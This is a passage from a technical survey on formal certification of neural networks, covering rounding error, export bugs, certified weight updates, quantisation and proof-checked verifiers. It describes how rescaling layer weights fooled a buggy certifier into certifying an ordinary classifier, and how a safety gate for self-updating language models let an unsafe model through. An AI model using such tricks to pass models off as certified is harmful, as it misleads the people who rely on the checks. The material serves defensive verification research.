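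They tested eight leading verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each piece, either from how they built the code or from exhaustive testing. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so about one definite verdict in five was wrong. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools often did not support mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying source code for these functions made little difference.

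The tools are improving unevenly, and since 2026 the main software verification competition has included these cases. For now they are useful for checking an activation function or a single layer, but they cannot replace a certifier that analyzes the whole network and adds a proved allowance for rounding.

### Results that vary with the batch

A fixed program can produce different results for the same input. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that programs for graphics processors divide their sums according to the size of the job, so the other requests in the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces this through the code of one attention program, where the batch size determines how many pieces each sum is split into. Splitting a model across a different number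 of processors can have a similar effect, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

Yuan and colleagues measured the effects of rounding on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They always chose the most probable next token, so that exact arithmetic would give identical answers, and tested 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model on a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

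The cause is small margins. In one pair of bfloat16 runs, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. A reasoning model chooses thousands of tokens, and after one different choice the rest of the text can diverge. A certificate for a whole answer would need the margin at every choice to exceed the rounding allowance.

An engineer can deal with a changing order of addition in two ways. The first is to use a bound that holds for every order, as Murray's does, although the version he checked in a proof assistant fixes one order. His float64 measurements also remain valid if the deployed program adds in a different order, because he uses them only to bound the exact network. The theory still assumes that each multiplication and addition rounds in the standard way. It does not cover Winograd convolution, which computes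 different products. TensorFlow replaces the very smallest float32 numbers with zero, so the theory needs slightly larger constants for it. Murray derived those constants, and their effect in float32 is negligible.

The second way is to fix the order. Thinking Machines Lab published programs in 2025 whose results do not depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. *DiFR* (2025) notes that results are identical only while the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same, and many real deployments mix them. Fixing the order makes the rounding error repeatable, which helps with testing, but does not remove it, so the certificate still needs an allowance for rounding.

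Neither remedy is enough for some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. If a sub-network has limited capacity, the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks process a token. The output would then depend on the batch even in exact arithmetic, so a certificate would have to cover the other users' requests as well as the input.

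## Keeping a certificate valid through export, compression and updates

A deployed network can differ from the certified one for reasons other than rounding. An engineer typically trains the network in one program, exports it to a file, certifies that file, runs the network in another program, and later compresses or retrains it. Any of these steps can change the function the network computes, and the certificate covers only the function that was checked.

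### Errors in the export chain

Many engineers train networks in PyTorch and export them as ONNX files. The runtime, the program that executes the network in the product, may load the ONNX file or get the model from PyTorch another way. A certificate for the file applies to the product only if the verifier and the runtime interpret the network as the same function.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe how this goes wrong. One common export method runs the model on a sample input and records the operations. If the model treats dark and bright images differently, the file may contain only the branch that the sample triggered. Other errors come from mismatched conventions. They are hard to notice because the network still runs and usually returns an output of the right shape:

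- **Padding.** Suppose a convolution reads three neighbouring values at a time and moves two places between readings. On the row a, b, c, d with a zero added at each end, it reads (0, a, b) and (b, c, d). With a single zero on the right, it reads (a, b, c) and (c, d, 0). Both versions return two numbers.
- **Masks.** In a language model, a causal mask stops each token from using later tokens. Without the mask the model still runs, but its outputs depend on text that it should not see.
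- **Broadcasting.** Libraries automatically stretch a vector to fit a table. Suppose a batch holds two inputs with two class scores each, and the network should add 0 to the first class and 2 to the second. If the program stretches the vector along the wrong axis, it adds 0 to both scores of the first input and 2 to both scores of the second, so neither margin changes.
- **Preprocessing.** Image software often divides pixel values by a standard deviation, such as 0.25. A change of 0.1 in the image then becomes 0.4 at the network's input, so a certified radius of 0.4 for the network is only 0.1 for the image.
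- **Operator versions.** ONNX defines its operations in numbered operator sets, and the definitions change. Before version 13, softmax flattened its input into a two-dimensional table. Since then it has worked along a single axis.
- **Fused kernels.** A kernel is a program for a graphics processor, and a fused kernel performs several of the graph's operations in one pass. Even a correct one may round differently, so the rounding allowance has to cover it.

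A property file doesn't prevent these mistakes. Roy and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB 2.0 query deliberately does not identify an ONNX file, so that engineers can re-export a model without rewriting the query. The same query therefore fits any network with the declared shapes and number types. The operator set comes from the model file, and engineers sometimes leave the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions out of their reports.

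*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined failures in the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters to ONNX. Faulty conversions were correlated with unusual models, but not with changes to the ONNX specification or with particular layers. An engineer with a custom architecture therefore has more reason to distrust the exported file than one with a standard network. Comparing the original and exported graphs node by node is not enough, because converters replace some operations with several others. For example, PyTorch's row maximum becomes two ONNX operations, one for the value and one for its position.

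### TorchLean

TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, avoids the export step for networks written in it. The engineer defines the network in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, with commands similar to PyTorch's. Lean turns the definition into a graph in which every node has an operation, a shape and an exact mathematical meaning.

Lean can then evaluate the same graph with real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals. At (1, 0.5), the example network's graph gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the scores lie within [1.1, 1.9] and [0.1, 0.9], so the first class always wins. Shapes are part of the types, so Lean rejects mismatched shapes before the program runs. Broadcasting must be written explicitly, and the attention mask is part of the definition of attention.

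The system is only partly proved:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Translation of a network definition into a graph | Proved for a simple class of programs |
| Gradients by backpropagation | Proved in exact arithmetic, given a correct derivative for each operation |
| Interval and CROWN bounds | Proved for some operations |
| Bounds from an outside solver | Lean recomputes or checks them |
| Lean's own model of float32 | Proved to match a standard rounding model when no value overflows |
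| Agreement between that model and a real processor | Assumed |
| CUDA kernels (programs for Nvidia graphics processors) | Assumed or tested |

The guarantee is weaker for imported networks, because a Python script outside Lean translates the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. When George and colleagues tested such files, they also ran the checker in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which Lean cannot reason about. A small program recomputed those results, but they are not complete formal proofs.

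TorchLean's certified examples are small. The first is a linear classifier with 64 inputs and 10 classes, which classified 349 of 360 digits correctly. TorchLean certified 318 of the 360 at an l∞ radius of 0.02. On 30 tasks with dense digit networks, interval propagation inside Lean proved none and CROWN proved 6. An outside solver found bounds for 13, but Lean had not checked those bounds. Evaluating float32 step by step in Lean is very slow. One stage of a search for a stable controller, with networks 100 units wide, took 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. TorchLean also runs transformers and image models, but only to demonstrate training and execution, without robustness certificates.

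Researchers have begun to formally verify GPU kernels. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) gave two language models 30 problems from KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch operations for which a model has to write fast kernels. Earlier work had shown that generated kernels can pass the benchmark's tests and still fail on other inputs. Fixed programs translate both the PyTorch specification and the CUDA code into Lean, and the language model has to prove that the two give the same float32 results.

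The proofs rest on several assumptions. The translation replaces parallel threads with a sequence of steps, which is valid only if the threads never interfere with each other, and a separate tool, VerCors, has to prove that they don't. Functions such as the exponential appear in Lean as unknown functions, so the kernel and the PyTorch program must use the same version of each. Browne and colleagues also trust the answers of an automatic solver. The proofs cover the CUDA source code but not the compiler that turns it into machine code.

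### Changes to the weights

Exporting a network should not change its weights, but compression and retraining are meant to change them. A change to the weights uses up the same margin as a change to the input.

Suppose W1 in the example network becomes W1 + E. At an input x, the change moves the first layer's output by at most ‖E‖ · ‖x‖, where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E. As before, the rest of the network multiplies this movement by at most √2. If the input may also move by r, its length can grow to ‖x‖ + r, so the answer stays the same if

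margin > L · r + √2 · ‖E‖ · (‖x‖ + r)

At (1, 0.5) the margin is 1, L is 2 and ‖x‖ is about 1.118. With a fixed input, any E with a spectral norm below 0.63 is safe. If the input may move by 0.2, the movement uses 0.4 of the margin and the limit on ‖E‖ falls to 0.32.

The limit of 0.63 is exact. The matrix E = [[−0.4, −0.2], [0.4, 0.2]] has a spectral norm of 0.632, and adding it to W1 makes both scores equal to 1. The rule of Evans and Tanner from the first section gives the same limit, because the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1.118 with respect to W1. The limit of 0.32 is below the true value of about 0.40 because the formula assumes that one movement of the input both lowers the margin and lengthens the input as fast as possible. In fact, the margin falls fastest in one direction and the input lengthens fastest in another.

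For a deeper layer, the engineer replaces √2 with the Lipschitz constant of everything after that layer, and ‖x‖ + r with a bound on the norm of the vector entering the layer. If several layers change, the engineer adds their contributions and computes the later layers' constants from the new weights. The limit applies to the total change since certification. Two updates of size 0.4 would each fall within a limit of 0.63, but together they could reach 0.8.

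Convolutions need extra care because they reuse each stored weight at many positions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a memory fault in such a weight changes every use of it, so a certifier that let only one use change would be unsound. If a single-channel convolution uses a weight at 1,000 positions and that weight changes by 0.01, the Frobenius norm of the layer's matrix changes by up to 0.32. The spectral norm of the change is only 0.01, because the changed entries lie along one diagonal. The same paper shows that exact verification with uncertain weights is hard in the worst case, by a reduction from a problem about solving polynomial equations in real numbers.

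### Accepting updates inside a ball

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) applies this idea to systems that keep updating themselves. A full safety check of one set of weights establishes a margin m. If L bounds how fast the system's behaviour can change with its weights, any new weights within a distance m/L of the checked ones are also safe. The operator can then accept an update by measuring only its distance from the checked weights. When the updates reach the m/L limit, the operator repeats the full check and measures later updates from the newly checked weights.

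The companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that the rule never accepts an unsafe update on the scenarios covered by the check. The short proof applies the Lipschitz inequality and requires an L that is valid throughout the ball.

#### Evidence from small controllers

The main experiment used a controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Scrivens tried 300 changes to the weights and multiplied the largest observed sensitivity by 2.5 to get L = 44.57. Dividing the margin of 0.326 by L gave a ball of radius 0.0073. All 200 random controllers tested inside the ball were safe, and each distance check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full check. However, the updates had to be tiny. The step size used elsewhere in the study was about 30 times larger, and at that size fewer than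 one update in a million would have landed inside the ball.

An L estimated from samples can be too low, so Scrivens also calculated constants. A worst-case formula gave 3,227, which Scrivens describes as 378 times too conservative. A calculation that follows the robot's actual path gave 112, or 13 times too conservative. With a margin of 0.326, these constants allow radii of about 0.0001 and 0.003.

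Based on such calculations, Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but the published derivation does not fully support this. The path-following method computes the sensitivity at the starting weights, while the rule requires an upper bound for all weights in the ball. The worst-case formula bounds the controller's output, but the margin is a distance between the robot's path and an obstacle.

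Another experiment used a robot arm and estimated constants. In one of its five runs, the rule accepted six unsafe updates out of 400 checks. A valid L would have made that impossible on the scenarios covered.

#### Evidence from language models

Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The added matrices had about 1.26 million parameters. The rule accepted 158 of the 200 training steps (79%) without a new safety check, and the model passed the check at each of the other 42 steps.

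The "zero detected violations" result comes from those 42 checks, which all used the same ten hostile prompts. Nobody ran the prompts on the 158 accepted versions, because the rule was meant to avoid that work. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the rule accepted 151 steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 checks and was unsafe at the end of training.

L was also an estimate, based on small trial changes to the weights and a safety factor of five. A more basic problem is that the safety score seems to be the share of prompts the model handles safely. With ten prompts, that share jumps by 0.1 when one answer changes between safe and unsafe, however small the change to the weights, so no finite L can bound the jump. A certificate would need a continuous score, such as the margins of the tokens in each answer.

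The companion paper's formula for L in transformers does not fill this gap. For a model of Qwen's size it gives a radius of 0.00011, enough for about two training steps, while the experiment used 0.011. Part of the difference comes from the margin, which appears to be 0.3 in the calculation and was 1 in the experiment. Even 0.00011 is too large, because the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the sensitivities of all later layers, and the published figures leave this product out. The earlier bounds for transformers showed that such products can be extremely large.

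A test on GPT-2 has a similar weakness. The estimated L would have allowed changes about 19 times as long as the whole vector of LoRA weights, so Scrivens capped the radius at half that vector's length. All 50 random changes inside the capped ball were safe, but this result may not hold for training, which moves the weights in chosen directions. For language models, the ball rule can currently help schedule safety tests, but it does not certify that an update is safe.

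### Boxes of safe weights

A ball constrains all weights alike, although some matter much more than others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues instead compute a separate range for each weight in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). Their program uses interval propagation with fixed inputs and varying weights, and enlarges the ranges as far as it can while keeping the worst-case accuracy on a test set above a chosen level. After later training, the owner moves each weight outside its range back to the nearest end.

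For the example network at (1, 0.5), suppose every entry of W1 may change by up to t. The first score can fall by 1.5t and the second can rise by 1.5t, so the answer holds for any t below 1/3. Neither this box nor the ball of radius 0.63 contains the other, because the ball allows a single weight to change by 0.6 and the box allows some combined changes with a spectral norm of almost 0.67.

The certificate concerns average accuracy, so it needs a correction for the size of the test set. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy in the box must therefore be at least 93.9% on the test set. This final calculation should use examples that the program did not use to choose the box.

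Changes in early layers pass through more of the network, so their interval bounds are looser. The program therefore gives early layers very narrow ranges, and in a deep network it may effectively freeze them. It also widened the ranges of unimportant weights first, so the largest boxes were not the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got better results by stopping early and keeping several boxes. They tested whole networks only on digits. On CIFAR-10 they updated just the last layer of an 18-layer network, and their language tests used classifiers built on embeddings from existing models.

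A box could still be useful to a manufacturer who has to justify updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has guidelines for pre-planned changes to medical software. The box guarantees the updated model's accuracy on the old task, but not on the new one.

### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, no weight in that range moves by more than half a step. The table applies the worst case to the example network at (1, 0.5).

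| Bits per weight | Largest change to a weight | Margin left | Input budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.988 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0 | none |

The budget falls faster than the margin because the rounded matrix may also have a larger spectral norm. Rounding changes nothing in this network because its weights, 1 and −1, are already among the levels. An engineer who has both the original and rounded weights should measure the actual change instead of assuming the worst case.

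Many quantised networks also use whole-number arithmetic and round the values passed between layers, so a proof for the original network no longer applies directly. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites cases in which a network verified in floating point became vulnerable after quantisation. Its method trains and verifies the quantised network itself.

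*QEBVerif* (2022) computes a sound bound on the difference between the outputs of the original and quantised networks over a region of inputs. If quantisation changes each of two class scores by at most 0.1, the margin between them falls by at most 0.2, so any certified margin above 0.2 still certifies the quantised network. This is useful when the original proof took a lot of computation. Verifying a quantised network exactly can be harder than verifying an idealised network with real-valued arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for properties written in terms of individual bits.

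Pruning sets some weights to zero, so the change E consists of the removed weights. Removing the second entry in the first row of W1 gives a change of norm 1, which is above the limit of 0.63, so the old certificate no longer applies. The pruned network may still be robust. Its scores at (1, 0.5) are 1 and 0.5 and its Lipschitz bound is 2.29, so a new certificate gives a budget of 0.22.

### Reusing an old proof

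For a global Lipschitz certifier, recertifying is usually simpler than reusing any of the old proof, because recomputing the norms of a small classifier takes only seconds. Reuse saves more time when the old proof required a long branch-and-bound search.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the tree of cases from the old proof and recomputes the bounds for each case with the new weights. At an l∞ radius of 0.45, the proof for the example network needed two cases, with the second unit on or off. After a small change to W1, the program can start from those two cases instead of first trying a proof without splitting. The method is sound because it reuses only the choice of cases and proves each one again. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar method to proofs by a logic-based solver. Both methods require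 the old and new networks to have the same structure.

Facts about which units can be on or off are riskier to reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of on/off states that the verifier has proved impossible, and reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on related queries. It reuses them only for narrower queries on the same network. For example, the example network's second unit is always on within an l∞ radius of 0.2 of (1, 0.5), and therefore also within 0.1. But if the second row of W1 changes from (1, −1) to (1, −1.5), the unit can switch off within 0.2, and a verifier that reused the old fact could miss a violation.

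When only the last layer changes, the ranges already computed for the earlier layers remain valid, and one algorithm in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) reuses them. Another verifies an interval of weights in advance and needs no new proof until a weight leaves its interval.

| Change | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|
| New file with the same weights and operations | Show that both files define the same function |
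| Weights still inside a certified ball or box | Measure the total change since certification and use the input radius certified with it |
| Weights outside it, same structure | Recertify, possibly starting from the old cases |
| New layers, activation functions or preprocessing | Recertify in full |
| New number format or kernels, same weights | Recompute the rounding allowance |
| Inputs outside the certified range | Certify the new range |

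### What the certificate has to record

An engineer can apply this table only if the certificate identifies exactly what the certifier analysed. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of a file changes, can identify the weights. The runtime should compute the hash when it loads the file, because even if an archived file matches the certificate, the product may be using a different one.

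The hash does not cover the arithmetic. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to record it. The paper certifies small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a specification, and lists the conditions for each certificate. Every certificate requires float32 or wider arithmetic with standard rounding. Several common settings break this condition: TF32 (a mode in which Nvidia processors shorten float32 numbers before multiplying), automatic switching to 16-bit formats, "fast-math" options that reorder calculations at lower precision, and convolution by the Winograd or Fourier method.

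Bhattacharjee and colleagues also record where each network stops being correct and a quick check for it. Their shortest-path network returns 4,096 for every longer distance, so the calling program should flag that output. Their calendar network returns a plausible weekday for dates outside 1600 to 2399, so the program has to check the date first.

A record for the example network might look like this:

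| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weight file |
| Graph | Hash of the ONNX file, ONNX version, operator set |
| Property | First class keeps the highest score; hash of the VNN-LIB file and its version |
| Operating range | Inputs less than 0.2 from (1, 0.5) in the l2 norm, with no preprocessing |
| Permitted updates | Total change to W1 below 0.3 in spectral norm |
| Number format | float32, round to nearest, 0.04 of the margin reserved for rounding |
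| Runtime | Software and driver versions, processor type, TF32 and fast-math off |
| Certifier | Program, version and settings |

Input movement uses 0.4 of the margin and the permitted updates use 0.56, which leaves 0.04 for rounding, far more than float32 needs here. Rounding in bfloat16 would need a worst-case allowance of about 0.14, so an operator who switched to it to save memory would void the certificate, even though the hash of the original weight file would still match.

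## Proving the certifier correct

A bug in the certifier can make the certificate false even if every other entry in that record is accurate. In the example from the first section, the code that Leino and colleagues published for globally robust training falsely reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy for an ordinary digit classifier. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in that code, none of them in the certification rule.

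### Three flaws in one certifier

The false 98.42% came from a precaution against dividing by zero. The code estimates each layer's norm by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 after every step by dividing it by its length. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to that length before dividing, which makes no difference at ordinary lengths. But if a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks the vector to a length of 10⁻¹⁰, so the code divides by a number 11 times too large. In a test on such a layer, it estimated the norm as 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

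To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of the digit classifier and doubled those in the last. This leaves the scores unchanged, but the estimated norm of the shrunken layer falls much too far. An attacker could publish the altered model and advertise it as robust, and anyone who checked it with this code would confirm the claim.

The code also mishandled ties. When looking for the strongest competitor, it set the score of every class tied for the highest to minus infinity, instead of only the chosen class's score. At (1, 0) in the example network, both scores are 1, so no competitor would remain and the code would certify the answer at any radius, although the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all scores equal to zero for three image classifiers, and the code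 certified them at every radius.

The remaining flaw was underflow. The square of a weight near 10⁻³⁸ is too small for float32, which rounds it to zero. For a network with two such weights, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and therefore certified every answer at every radius.

### A certifier proved in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each procedure, the programmer states what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the guarantee for every permitted input.

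The certifier works in two stages. It first computes an upper bound on each layer's norm by Gram iteration and combines the norms into one constant L for each pair of classes. Later, for each answer to be certified, it takes the network's scores, a radius and the stored constants, and applies the certification rule. The guarantee for this later stage is, in outline:

if the program certifies scores y at radius r, then for every network N and input x with N(x) = y, and for which the stored constants are valid, N gives the same answer at every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

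A program with any of the three flaws could not meet the guarantees. Certifying the tie at (1, 0) would break the guarantee above, since an arbitrarily small move changes the answer. A constant that is too small would break the first stage's guarantee. Underflow cannot occur because Dafny compiles its real numbers to exact fractions. For the network with two tiny weights, the proved certifier returned a constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², while the true value is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. The certifier's square-root routine approaches the answer from above and stops once a step improves it by less than 10⁻¹¹, so the result is very loose but safe.

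The loop that multiplies the norms shows how such a proof works. It starts at the output layer and multiplies by the norm of one earlier layer at a time. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that must hold on every pass. Here, the invariant is that the current number is a valid constant for the layers processed so far. Dafny checks that this holds for the output layer alone and that multiplying by one more norm preserves it. When the loop ends, all the layers have been processed, so the number is a valid constant for the whole network.

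The proof assumes three textbook facts: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about matrix norms that ensure that Gram iteration gives an upper bound. Users also have to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. The specification covers only dense ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that they compute with exact real numbers. The false float32 certificates that Murray later found for this certifier are therefore consistent with its proof.

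A program that never certified anything would still meet the specification, so the proved program's usefulness has to be measured. It certified almost as many images as the unproved code did on the same networks. Certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network, so the slowest part is the exact arithmetic in the first stage.

### A proved theory and an unproved program

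Murray removed the assumption that the network uses exact arithmetic, but proved less of the software correct. He checked his theory of rounding in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, building on an existing library of proofs about floating-point linear algebra. He did not prove the correctness of the program that issues the certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of Python.

The Rocq proofs assume that a spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties, such as ‖AᵀA‖ = ‖A‖². They also use up to six general axioms from Rocq's standard library, mostly about classical logic and the real numbers. A Rocq command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so readers don't have to search the proofs for hidden assumptions. For Murray's numbered results, it lists no axioms beyond these 16.

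This is good evidence that the formulas are right, but a programmer can still copy a correct formula wrongly. Murray therefore compared the Python program with the Dafny certifier on three image classifiers. The parts that assume exact arithmetic gave identical outputs. The rounding allowances, the newest part of the method, have the weakest check because there was no proved program to compare them with. For those, Murray relied on a careful audit and on the fact that the program rejected every false certificate he had found earlier. Rocq can generate a program directly from a formal definition, which Murray names as the way to close this gap.

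### Checking the answer instead of the program

Dafny worked for the Lipschitz certifier because that certifier is a short calculation. Branch-and-bound verifiers are much larger, and their developers keep adding new techniques. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving such tools correct as often intractable. The alternative is to have the unproved verifier write out a proof of each answer, which a small separate program then checks.

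Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input, but a report that a property holds usually comes with no evidence. In the annual competition, Ladner and colleagues accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false report can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

The earlier branch-and-bound proof for the example network shows what a written proof can contain. Around (1, 0.5) with an l∞ radius of 0.45, x₁ is at least 0.55 and x₂ is at least 0.05. A violation would need scores with s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0. The first unit is always on, and the proof has two cases:

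- If the second unit is on, s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first and adding twice the bound on x₂ gives s₁ − s₂ ≥ 0.1, a contradiction.
- If it is off, s₂ = 0. Adding the bounds on x₁ and x₂ to the equation for s₁ gives s₁ ≥ 0.6, again a contradiction.

The verifier only has to record the split and the multipliers (1, −1 and 2 in the first case). Finding suitable multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

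### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou, a verifier based on linear programming and case splitting, was the first to produce such proofs. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker examined 113 proofs with more than 1.46 million cases in total, and accepted every case in 97 of the proofs. Some of the proofs were wrong, although Marabou's final answers were right. The proofs also left out Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search starts.

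Marabou's original proof checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic and had not been proved correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and proved that if the checker accepts a proof, the constraints have no solution. The new checker took on average 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou's original solving and checking.

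The proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Marabou also records every intermediate fact it derives, even those the final proof does not need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each contradiction and delete the facts that were not needed to derive it. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

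*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool from the same group that combines Marabou with a logic solver. The tool writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several independent checkers can read. The table gives its results on one processor core with the Carcara checker. The times are averages over the problems that every tested version solved.

| Benchmark | Units per network | Proofs valid / with gaps / invalid | Solving | Checking |
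|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 97 / 1 / 0 | 256 s | 173 s |
| Controllers (Cersyve) | 64 to 198 | 6 / 2 / 1 | 90 s | 80 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 203 / 0 / 0 | 19 s | 50 s |
| Handwritten digits | 512 to 1,024 | 204 / 0 / 0 | 58 s | 9 s |

Carcara found 510 of these 514 proofs (99.2%) fully valid. The paper's text gives over 99.9%, which its table does not support. Picid reported another 54 properties as proved without a completed check, because either preprocessing settled them without producing a proof or Carcara ran out of time or memory.

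The failures are the best evidence that written proofs are useful. On one controller problem, Picid wrongly reported that the property held, while Marabou found a violation. Picid's proof had gaps at the steps it could not justify, so a user who required a complete proof would have rejected an answer that otherwise looked no different from a correct one.

### Proofs from faster verifiers

Marabou and Picid are slower than the best branch-and-bound tools, so Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer adapted two of those tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, to produce proofs. Their proof format, introduced in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), records only which units are on or off in each case. For the example network, the core of the proof would be two lines, one for each state of the second unit.

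This makes the proofs compact but leaves more work for the checker. The checker rebuilds the constraints for each case and runs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to confirm that they have no solution. A case may leave hundreds of units undecided, so Gurobi may need to search further. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for either verifier, but its verdict also depends on Gurobi, which is large and closed-source and uses floating-point arithmetic.

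Duong and colleagues tested 400 problems on 16 image classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, allowing 1,000 seconds to solve each problem and check its proof. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its original checker completed 70. On convolutional networks, the counts were 177 and 1. Part of this gap comes from NeuralSAT's faster verification rather than the new checker. Proofs averaged 95 cases for NeuralSAT and 230 for alpha-beta-CROWN, although some had more than 10,000.

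A certificate format could combine small proofs with exact checking. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that verifiers record the multipliers as exact fractions, including those for intermediate bounds, so that a checker needs no outside solver. The paper demonstrates this on worked examples. In TorchLean, George and colleagues split the work between verifier and checker in a similar way.

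### What the user still has to trust

Each approach draws the trust boundary in a different place:

| Approach | What has been proved | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certifier in Dafny | The certifier's code | Dafny, three facts about norms, exact arithmetic in the network |
| Murray's certifier | The theory, including rounding | Rocq, 16 axioms, 2,000 lines of Python, standard rounding on the processor |
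| Marabou with the Imandra checker | The checker's code | Imandra, preprocessing, the translation of the network into constraints, exact arithmetic in the network |
| Picid with Carcara | Each answer, if its proof has no gaps | Carcara, preprocessing, the translation, exact arithmetic in the network |
| NeuralSAT or alpha-beta-CROWN with the 800-line checker | Each answer, if Gurobi is right | The checker, Gurobi, the translation, exact arithmetic in the network |

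Only Murray's approach covers rounding in the network's arithmetic, but it also depends on the most unproved custom code. An engineer who deploys a network in float32 is probably still better served by Murray's certifier than by a fully proved one for exact arithmetic. Checking the Python program can close the gap in Murray's approach, but further work on the Dafny proof would not make its specification describe float32.

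Written proofs also take computing time for every answer. Picid has to split each digit problem into nine, one for each competing class. At 9 seconds per check, one image takes about 84 seconds, and 10,000 images would take nearly ten days on one core. The Dafny certifier needs about 80 seconds for 10,000 images once it has its constants. Several minutes per proof is acceptable for a collision-avoidance controller with a few dozen properties, but proving the certifier once makes more sense for a large image collection.

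### The effort of proving

Tobler and colleagues cite a long-standing estimate, based on an operating-system kernel, that proving a program correct takes about ten times the effort of writing it. By that ratio, proving a 20,000-line verifier correct would take as much work as writing 200,000 lines, and the developers would have to repair the proof after every change. Proving a checker of a few hundred lines is far more realistic.

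This estimate is probably too high now that AI can help with proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his project, including for the Rocq proofs and the Python program. Rocq checks every step of a proof, so he did not have to trust the AI's reasoning there. He audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself, because Rocq cannot check whether they express what he meant. For example, if a typing error made the condition on x′ impossible to satisfy, Rocq would accept a proof that every network is robust. The Python program had no automatic check like Rocq's, so proving it correct is now the more valuable use of AI.

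### Bugs in proof assistants

Proof assistants can have bugs too. Lean, like Rocq, checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel can let it accept a proof of a false statement, which can then be used to prove any other statement.

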